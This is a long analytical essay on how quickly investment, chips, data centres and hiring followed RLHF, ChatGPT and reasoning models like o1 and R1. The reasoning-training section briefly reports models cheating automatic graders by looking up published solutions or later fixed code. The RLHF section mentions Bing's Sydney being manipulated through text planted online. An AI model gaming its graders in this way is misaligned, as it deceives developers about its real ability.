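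| Starting point | Date | Months to Microsoft's investment after ChatGPT (January 2023) | Months to Scale AI's $1 billion round (May 2024) | Months to Meta's stake in Scale AI (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF paper | June 2017 | 67 | 83 | 96 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 32 | 48 | 61 |
| InstructGPT paper | March 2022 | 10 | 26 | 39 |

Microsoft's investment came 32 months after GPT-3, the first model worth training with RLHF, which is close to the lag for the transformer. But Microsoft was paying for a company with a hugely popular product and the computing to run it, and RLHF was only one ingredient. The two Scale deals are more specific to human data, though Meta's came after the labelling companies had built a business worth billions of dollars a year.

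The first money is harder to date because OpenAI paid for the early language experiments from its own budget and didn't publish the amounts. The best candidate for the first outside money is Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, 47 months after the paper. Two of the paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, co-founded the company, and its first research paper was about training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. But Amodei and Brown had also worked on GPT-3, so investors may have been paying for that experience instead.

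### Did safety researchers speed up commercial AI?

Christiano and colleagues presented the 2017 work as a way to reduce the mismatch between what people want and what AI systems pursue. Several of the researchers saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Critics argue that it mainly turned language models into products, which brought in money and left less time to make AI safe.

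Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes this case at length in *What just happened?* (2026). In 2021, some of OpenAI's safety-minded researchers joined WebGPT, a project that let a language model look things up online, partly on the argument that this would make the model more honest. By Ngo's account, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and its question-and-answer format, as well as techniques from InstructGPT.

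Ngo also describes a less direct effect. Human feedback works poorly on weak models, so people who wanted to study it had a reason to build stronger ones. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough that people could discuss human values with it. Irving later moved to DeepMind, knowing that OpenAI had unpublished models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. If Ngo is right, safety researchers helped start the race to build language models, as well as helping to make the models pleasant to use.

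Christiano defends the work, arguing that more ambitious safety methods also involve learning from expensive human judgements, so someone had to get the basic version working first. Christiano also thinks RLHF mattered little commercially, and that training on examples of good dialogue, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. On this view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Christiano does concede that there is a stronger case against safety researchers for their part in training large language models.

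Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF.

Much depends on whether supervised training would have worked as well. Ngo cites InstructGPT's best-known result, in which a small model beat one more than 100 times larger, but wrongly describes the larger model, the original GPT-3, as having had supervised fine-tuning. A more relevant result from the same paper is that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model about 73% of the time to a model of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning added something. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI could have done as well by using the same labour to write more example dialogues,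 because the RLHF model was trained on the rankings as well as the examples.

Habryka and Ngo also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies in early 2023. They say it had no RLHF, but Habryka's source was an informed guess by Gwern. The chatbot also searched the web, which let users manipulate it by planting text online. Demis Hassabis's testimony is stronger evidence. He had expected reinforcement learning to be too simple to work on DeepMind's chatbot, and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

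The other disagreement is whether someone else would soon have done the same. Habryka noted that no laboratory outside Christiano's circle had an RLHF system when ChatGPT came out, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had built one too, but Irving led that project. The long lag supports Habryka, because the method was public and cheap for five years and companies with a strong commercial reason to use it didn't. But for the first three of those years, no model was good enough to make it worthwhile. By 2021, Google researchers and others were also training models to follow instructions, using collections of existing language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models almost 80% of the time. Others had therefore seen the problem but had a worse solution, which suggests that RLHF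 brought a good product forward by months or a couple of years rather than decades.

Gleave, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that safety researchers should aim for techniques good enough to give developers a competitive advantage, because many developers in several countries now build advanced models and the least safe one sets the level of risk. RLHF fits that description better than almost any other safety technique. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues in effect that this usefulness is the problem, because much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities and others can adapt the same techniques to build less safe models.

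Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by $10 billion once Habryka explained that the total was $200 billion to $500 billion. They still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Neither estimate comes from a model that anyone could check, and both predate most of the later spending.

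## How quickly did money follow chat assistants?

Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI on January 23, 2023, 54 days after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT can't have prompted the deal, because the two companies had been negotiating since the previous summer, so this gap isn't comparable to the much longer capital lags for convolutional networks, the transformer and RLHF. The first commitment of at least $1 billion that investors clearly made after seeing ChatGPT came in June 2023, seven months after its release. Chip sales jumped at about the same time, and most of the large data centres built for the new demand opened in 2024 and 2025.

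### Google's chatbots

Google had a good chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a network with 2.6 billion weights trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Judges rated whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. The second question was necessary because vague replies can make sense. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it averaged 35%. Meena averaged 79%, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best existing chatbots tested.

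Meena's score also improved steadily as the model got better at predicting text. OpenAI published its scaling laws in the same month, January 2020, showing how to improve prediction by spending more on computing. Anyone who read both papers had reason to expect that a much larger model would hold a much better conversation.

Meena clearly beat the existing chatbots, so it arguably meets the definition of a demonstration. But Google's researchers had designed the test themselves, and it measured small talk, which few people would pay for. Google also published sample conversations without releasing the chatbot, so investors couldn't try it.

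Its successor, LaMDA, was much larger. Google announced the chatbot on May 18, 2021, and The Next Web (2021) described conversations in which it played the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that the largest version had 137 billion weights and had trained on 1,024 of Google's own chips for almost 58 days. That works out at about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, then its best-known language model.

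Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did much less to prevent harmful replies or false statements. They paid people to rate replies, then used the ratings to train the model to filter out its own unsafe answers. They also taught it to look up facts with a search engine. Both methods helped, but LaMDA still did worse than people on safety and accuracy, so the risk to Google's search business remained.

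Anthropic also had an assistant in 2022. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back to avoid starting a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The explanation makes Anthropic look good, but the decision hurt the company commercially, since rivals took the lead in the market.

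### What OpenAI added

OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post for ChatGPT that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. This time trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, the problem Google had been trying to fix in LaMDA.

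OpenAI called the release a free research preview. Board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to testimony reviewed by GeekWire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but conceded that he probably hadn't emailed members about this release.

Demand soon exceeded the available computing power. In late January 2023 Altman told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. GeekWire also reports the widely quoted figure of 100 million users within two months. Six million users a day is about 186 million visits a month, or fewer than two for each of 100 million people, so both figures can be true only if most people used it rarely.

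The lag to a billion-dollar commitment depends heavily on which of these chatbots is the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Months to Microsoft's investment (January 2023) | Months to Inflection's funding round (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena paper | January 2020 | 36 | 41 |
| LaMDA announcement | May 2021 | 20 | 25 |
| LaMDA paper | January 2022 | 12 | 17 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 2 | 7 |

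Meena is the right starting point for measuring how long the idea of a large neural chatbot went without outside money, but ChatGPT is a much better one for measuring how quickly investors react to something they can try themselves. The two are nearly three years apart, mostly because Google decided not to release its chatbots to the public.

### A deal already under way

Microsoft and OpenAI described their January 2023 deal only as a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", and DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted that Microsoft hadn't disclosed the amount. Quartz reported that testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the companies later put it at $10 billion.

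Microsoft was planning its $10 billion investment in OpenAI months before ChatGPT's release. Musk's lawyer showed the jury an email in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. GeekWire dates the email to April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing the investment, but its earlier report on the court documents says negotiations began that summer. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft considered the investment internally for a few months before formal talks.

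SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on October 21, almost six weeks before ChatGPT. In January, Fortune (2023) repeated a report that documents sent to investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal. If that was the same deal, the companies finished about three weeks late.

ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed the amount either. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her 2022 notes that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before making its next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

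The revenue target suggests one way ChatGPT could have helped. Microsoft wanted evidence that people would pay for OpenAI's models. At $20 a month, OpenAI's later subscription price, about 420,000 subscribers would bring in $100 million a year. OpenAI had turned away more than 100 times that many people. Microsoft might well have been more nervous about signing if ChatGPT had failed.

The deal also took scarce computing power away from Microsoft's own AI teams, because, Nadella testified, the company couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. He called the decision a "one-way door". A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the total of $13 billion it had committed, or about seven times its money, although Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. By mid-2026, GeekWire reports, Microsoft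 expected its total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running the models, to exceed $100 billion, more than ten times the $10 billion investment.

### Weeks to the first money, months to the first billion

The first money that was clearly a response to ChatGPT came from its users. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus subscriptions on February 1, 2023, nine weeks after the launch. Nadella had been asking about a paid version since mid-January, and Altman hurried mainly because the company had run out of computing capacity.

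The first new billion-dollar commitment went to Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. Inflection had launched a chat assistant called Pi the month before, so the money was clearly for work that depended on the method. The company had raised money before ChatGPT, but far less. Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic in September, and Google committed up to $2 billion to Anthropic in October.

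Unlike the transformer's lag before ChatGPT, the lag for chat assistants doesn't depend on a single confident buyer. Without Inflection's funding round, it would have been ten months, measured to Amazon's investment in Anthropic. But the investors were less independent than they appear. Microsoft backed both OpenAI and Inflection, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon as its main cloud provider, so some of Amazon's money would return as payment for computing.

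Ordinary startup investors reacted about as quickly, in smaller rounds. Also in June 2023, Cohere raised $270 million, and the French company Mistral raised €105 million when it was a few weeks old. Most startup investors had waited at least four years after the transformer paper.

### Funding for generative AI

Stanford HAI's annual series on private investment in generative AI begins in 2019. Its charts give a number only for the latest year. Some earlier totals can be calculated from the growth rates in each edition, but not those for 2020 and 2021. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

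| Year | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 0.8 | – | – |
| 2022 | about 2.8 | about 4.0 | – |
| 2023 | 25.2 | about 28.6 | – |
| 2024 | – | 33.9 | less than 57 |
| 2025 | – | – | 170.9 |

Investment broke clearly from its earlier trend within thirteen months of ChatGPT's release. It grew by about 50% a year between 2019 and 2022, then rose ninefold in 2023 by the first edition's figures, or sevenfold by the second's. Total corporate investment in AI fell that year.

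The size of the break is less certain. Microsoft negotiated its $10 billion deal before ChatGPT, and if the series counts it in full, it makes up about 40% of the first edition's total for 2023. Removing it would leave $15.2 billion, still more than five times the 2022 figure, but the headline ninefold increase overstates how much ChatGPT changed investors' minds.

The 2024 figure has probably also changed between editions. Stanford HAI now says that investment grew by more than 200% in 2025, so the 2024 total must have been below $57 billion. The earlier figure of $33.9 billion would imply growth of about 400%, which Stanford HAI would be unlikely to describe as "more than 200%".

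By 2025, generative AI was receiving almost half of all private investment in AI, but only 311 of the 3,499 newly funded AI companies, or 9%, worked on it. Most of the money went to existing developers. OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round alone would account for 31% of the 2025 total.

Like Quid's total for all AI, the series leaves out companies' internal spending. It also excludes listed companies, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), so it doesn't include Google's spending to catch up with ChatGPT.

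### Quarters to chip orders

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every three months, and these figures are the best public evidence of when companies began buying chips in much larger numbers.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 3.83 |
| January 2023 | 3.62 |
| April 2023 | 4.28 |
| July 2023 | 10.32 |
| October 2023 | 14.51 |
| January 2024 | 18.40 |

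Nvidia's data-center revenue fell slightly in the quarter when ChatGPT came out and rose by 18% in the next. It then more than doubled in the three months to July 2023. Investors learned of the jump on May 24, just under six months after ChatGPT's release, when Nvidia forecast total revenue of $11 billion for that quarter, about 50% more than in the previous one.

Customers must have ordered earlier, since Nvidia could hardly have forecast such a large increase without orders in hand. Orders probably began to increase between January and April 2023, two to five months after ChatGPT's release. This would fit with Altman's messages about running out of capacity in January.

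The switch to the H100 accounts for some of this growth, and data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment and chips for other uses. But a new chip alone doesn't easily explain why revenue rose almost fivefold from October 2022 to January 2024.

OpenAI's computing costs grew even faster. Stanford HAI, using estimates collected by Epoch AI, puts them at about $0.4 billion in 2022 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 39-fold increase. OpenAI paid most of this to cloud providers as rent, and those providers had to buy and house the chips.

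### Capital expenditure

The response appears later in those providers' annual accounts than in Nvidia's. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had capital expenditure of roughly $150 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, so the total alone shows no effect from ChatGPT for more than a year.

The four companies changed what they were buying, which the total doesn't show. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after expanding during the pandemic, and Meta was reducing its spending. Meanwhile, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by $32 billion between the financial year ending in January 2023 and the next, and the four companies were among its largest customers. They could buy many more AI chips in 2023 without raising their overall spending.

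Their combined total rose to between $230 billion and $250 billion in 2024, depending on how one counts leased equipment. For 2025 it was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Figures for individual companies can differ widely between sources. Stanford HAI credits Google with more than $150 billion in 2025, whereas its parent, Alphabet, reported about $91 billion in its accounts.

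According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they would spend as much as $740 billion, almost five times the 2022 total.

Commitments for later years are even larger. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle, as of late October. The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it can't be compared directly with a year's capital expenditure.

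By 2025 this spending also paid for reasoning models, coding agents and image generators, so not all of it was a delayed response to ChatGPT. The increase in 2024 is easier to connect with chat assistants because companies had planned much of it before the first reasoning models came out that September.

### Years to running data centres

Three large projects show how long it takes to turn money into working computers.

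| Site | Start | First use at scale | Build time so far | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis, Tennessee | work begins, about May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 21 months |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene, Texas | construction begins, June 2024 | September 2025 | 15 months | 34 months |
| Amazon, for Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon announces $11 billion project, April 2024 | October 2025 | 18 months | 35 months |

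xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, set up its Memphis site exceptionally fast. By its own account, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there after 122 days. The company moved into an empty factory instead of building one, and brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't yet supply enough power. Other companies could do the same only where they had a suitable building and permission to generate electricity on site.

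The two new campuses took well over a year to reach first use, and construction continued at both after that. The table slightly understates their build times because it leaves out the earlier work of finding land and arranging power. Epoch AI's estimate of about two years for the largest data centres therefore looks reasonable.

Most of the delay came before construction started. None of these three projects began until at least seventeen months after ChatGPT's release. Companies probably used up the space and power in their existing data centres first, which was much faster than building new ones. They may also have waited to see whether demand would last.

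The delay barely slowed public use of chat assistants. ChatGPT ran on computers that Microsoft already had, and it gained tens of millions of users within weeks. Outside researchers could test InstructGPT through OpenAI's paid service from January 2022, about ten months before a closely related model was in mass use. Anyone who started with ChatGPT itself had almost no lead time. New data centres affected how many people could use later models and how large those models could be.

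### Hiring

Employers took about a year to start asking for generative AI skills in large numbers. Lightcast counted 15,741 US job advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of the AI Index. The number quadrupled to about 66,000 in 2024, the second year after ChatGPT's release, then roughly doubled to 138,188 in 2025.

Demand for more specific skills also grew. Between 2024 and 2025, advertisements mentioning large language models doubled to 38,526, and those mentioning prompt engineering, or writing effective instructions for a model, more than tripled to 22,227. These counts can't be added because a single advertisement can mention more than one skill.

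Only roughly one in seven US AI job advertisements mentioned generative AI in 2025, still a minority. This share is based on a total of about 995,000 advertisements, which Stanford HAI's figures for California imply. The rest listed other AI skills or simply "artificial intelligence", a term that many employers may have added because of ChatGPT without changing the job much.

Like the capital expenditure figures, the job advertisements show when ordinary companies acted, which was later than the developers did. OpenAI was already expanding its sales staff in 2022 to meet Microsoft's revenue target, but its early hires would barely change a national count.

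### GPT-4 before the public saw it

OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), training finished in August 2022. OpenAI announced the model on March 14, 2023, so it stayed private for about seven months.

Some of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, Sydney, to testers on February 7 and confirmed only on the day of the announcement that it had been running on GPT-4. Outsiders could therefore study an early version for five weeks before they learned which model it was.

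Microsoft had known about GPT-4 for much longer. Jordi Ribas, who led its work on search, wrote in *Building the New Bing* (2023) that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and that it was "game-changing". The two companies began negotiating the $10 billion investment at about that time. GPT-4 can't fully explain the investment, because Nadella was already considering it in April, before the model had finished training. But Microsoft did see what the model could do several months before ChatGPT's public release.

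If GPT-4 was the demonstration that mattered to Microsoft, the company took about five months to invest, rather than 54 days. Other investors took seven months to react to ChatGPT, though they had to judge OpenAI's progress from a product built on a model that had finished training in early 2022.

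## What happened when reasoning models arrived and the money was already there?

OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it a little over four months later. OpenAI trained o1's successor with ten times as much reasoning compute, and neither company had to wait for new investors. The first reported plan to spend $1 billion on the method itself came a year after o1, so the capital lag was longer than the seven months for chat assistants. The lag is a poor guide to how fast developers moved in this case, because they could switch chips they already had to the new method.

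### Rewards from a program

Reasoning training mostly rewards a model for answers that a program can check, whereas RLHF rewards it for answers that people would probably prefer. A developer gives the model a maths problem with a known solution, or software that fails its tests. The model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and then answers. A program scores the answer by comparing it with the solution or running the tests. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

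In the version DeepSeek used, the model tries each problem several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. An attempt with score r gets the weight (r − m)/s, where m is the average score for that problem and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

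Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy training problems, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt may be thousands of words long, so hard problems take a lot of computing power.

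Automatic grading doesn't stop a model from scoring well for the wrong reason. Some models have searched for a published solution, or looked up a later version of the software where a programmer had already fixed the fault. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of a training problem.

Reasoning models still go through RLHF, which shapes their manner and character. RLHF needed very little computing power, while reasoning training can use far more.

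### What o1 showed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's leading model at the time. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 beat experts with doctorates OpenAI had recruited. It did less well at ordinary writing, and people did not prefer the preview version to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

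OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME results. They show accuracy rising steadily with each multiplication of the computing used for reinforcement learning and of the time the model spends thinking. Rivals therefore had evidence on the first day that spending more on computing would improve results, although OpenAI left the actual amounts of computing off the charts. After the transformer paper, researchers took two and a half years to publish comparable evidence.

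Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much ordinary training to match o1 on the science questions. Training o1 had probably taken less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o. Estimates of the method's gain for other models and tests ranged from none to a hundredfold, with about tenfold in the middle. A tenfold gain may be more than the transformer contributed on such tests.

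Part of the gain came from letting the models think for longer, which costs money with each use. The tests also favoured the method, since many had easy-to-check answers. Models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and they gained little at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

At first, reasoning training reduced the need for capital. In an illustrative example with round numbers from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training.

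### Four months to a copy

Other developers released reasoning models soon after o1.

| Model | Developer | Released | Time after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite (preview) | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 24 weeks |

R1 was the most important of these for outsiders because DeepSeek described its method and let anyone download the weights. Its scores were very similar to o1's. Researchers had waited 23 months for a model they could download that matched GPT-3.

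Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million and used about a fifth as much computing as DeepSeek had used to pretrain the underlying model. OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2024 was about 5,000 times that cost. Any large developer could have paid for the experiment without raising more money from investors.

The table probably makes the copying look faster than it was. DeepSeek published its algorithm for comparing attempts in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working on the problem. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. If so, it began spending on the method at least eight months before the demonstration.

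A company could release a reasoning model before it had mastered the method. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each laboratory's progress on an index that combines many benchmarks (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

Anthropic's pace doubled once, as OpenAI's had, and nostalgebraist suspects this happened because large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year later. Many people instead credit coding agents, which were by then helping Anthropic's researchers. But if agents had added a second boost on top of reasoning training, one might expect Anthropic's pace to have doubled twice. The data are sparse, but on this reading a rich laboratory needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method it could already afford.

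### How the compute forecast turned out

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. A chart in the launch video showed that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers reasoning training alone. Epoch AI reasoned that growth this fast couldn't last. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from roughly R1's level, by 2026 it would catch up with the total compute used in the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

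R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every four months and compute for the largest runs grew fourfold a year, a 170-fold gap would close in about eleven months.

The gap closed even sooner at xAI, by the company's own account. In July 2025, ten months after o1, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart showing as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so the reinforcement learning may have cost some $250 million. If the chart measures chip time, though, reinforcement learning could have used only about a fifth as many operations as pretraining, because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text.

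The other developers moved at different speeds. In November 2025 Toby Ord judged in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equality but were "probably not far off". Kourabi and Patel (2026) give lower figures for two developers in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They think Google used less than 5% as much computing on post-training (everything after pretraining) as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the share was still small for Gemini 3. The figure for Alibaba's Qwen models was about 5%.

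So the forecast was roughly right for the fastest companies and wrong for at least two large ones. Developers keep these figures confidential, so outsiders can't properly check it for the models of late 2026. An equal split of compute may not be the best target. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to experiments with small models and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are far larger, so the best share for them could be different.

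Much of the growth came from shifting computing power from one use to another. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from the training that followed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's overall spending on research computing still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

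Developers that ran short of computing could also rent it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was renting chips to Anthropic and Google for $26 billion a year.

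### Spending on training environments

Pretraining could use existing internet text, but someone has to make most of the problems for reasoning training. Models work on these problems in training environments, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of software with the tools to run it. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. Spending on environments is the best evidence of investment specific to reasoning training, because chips have many other uses.

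In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to prices Barber and Denain collected, a copy of a website cost about $20,000, a good replica of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000, and a single task usually cost between $200 and $2,000. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would pay for half a million tasks.

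By January 2026 more than 35 companies were selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Anthropic was buying from over a dozen of them. Kourabi and Patel think OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall.

By July the market was much bigger. Kan and colleagues report that Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which had moved from human data into environments, each had revenue of at least $1 billion a year, and that laboratories would pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. Mechanize, a newer company, pays software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, which comes to about $8,000 a task in wages alone.

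SemiAnalysis's analysts estimated that laboratories' data budgets for 2026 would exceed $10 billion, according to 许's account of their discussion, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. Suppliers' known revenue is perhaps a third of that. Either laboratories spend the rest on work they do themselves, or the estimate is too high.

In late May 2026, Meta announced a new in-house organisation in which about 3,000 engineers would make training tasks and environments full-time. If each engineer costs Meta more than about $333,000 a year, which seems likely, the total is over $1 billion a year.

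These are the main candidates for the end of the capital lag.

| Commitment | Date | Months after o1 | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | October 2024 | less than 1 | investors were negotiating before o1 came out, and the money was for the whole company |
| Anthropic discusses over $1 billion for environments | September 2025 | 12 | a reported discussion may not have become a commitment |
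| Meta assigns 3,000 engineers to training tasks | May 2026 | 20 | the cost is an estimate |

The lag is therefore 12 months on a lenient reading and 20 on a strict one. The first money came much sooner, in December 2024, when OpenAI began selling a $200-a-month subscription twelve weeks after o1's debut. The subscription's main attraction was a version of o1 that ran longer before answering.

Even $1 billion a year on environments is small beside what these companies spend on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 2.5% of its annual computing bill. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the harder problem was finding people who could supervise a growing number of task writers and keep the quality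 up, and more money doesn't solve that quickly.

### Thirty days to adopt a method, if anyone notices it

Since R1, researchers have published improvements to reasoning training faster than anyone can try them. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) compared papers from January 2025 to June 2026 with the code of seven open-source frameworks that people use to run reinforcement learning on language models. Of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method, only 37 (2.3%) had their method added to any of the frameworks by October 2026.

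The few that succeeded did so quickly. For 42 papers with exact dates, the median time from a paper's first version to working code in a framework was 30.5 days. (Some of the 42, mostly technical reports on new models, are not among the 1,598.) A method called GSPO took three days, and all seven frameworks now have it. In five cases the code appeared before the paper.

Frameworks never adopt most new methods, but when they do adopt one, it typically takes 30 days. They adopted five to seven methods from each quarter's papers within 180 days, even as the number of papers per quarter rose from 72 to 386, so the share adopted fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

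Of the 1,561 methods that no framework adopted, maintainers publicly rejected only 12, and 1,500 never came up in the frameworks' public discussions. Publishing code didn't seem to help adoption, since 44% of both adopted and other papers had done so. Testing at scale may have helped. Among papers from 2025, 41% of those adopted had trained a model with at least 30 billion weights, compared with 10% of the rest.

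That is only an association, and the most useful problems may simply turn up in large models. But it suggests one way that capital still matters when adoption takes a month, because a group that can't afford a large test may find it harder to get noticed. A framework can also include a method that nobody uses, and the study had no access to the private software of companies such as OpenAI.

### Ord's argument about diminishing returns

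Developers could respond to o1 so quickly partly because they started from almost nothing. Ord argues that this advantage soon runs out. In OpenAI's two charts, giving o1 100 times as much thinking time raised its AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart shows roughly the same rate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

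Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute while it is a small part of that total. Suppose it uses a fraction s of the compute used for pretraining. Making it ten times larger multiplies the total by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s). The total rises by 9% if s is 0.01, but 5.5-fold if s is 1, as on xAI's chart. A company that had been getting a better model with little extra compute would then need several times as many chips for the same improvement.

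Ord also estimates that the computing power used for reinforcement learning would have to grow a million-fold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that trained it. This estimate combines several rough ratios, one of them from work on board games, so it is much less reliable than the reading of OpenAI's charts.

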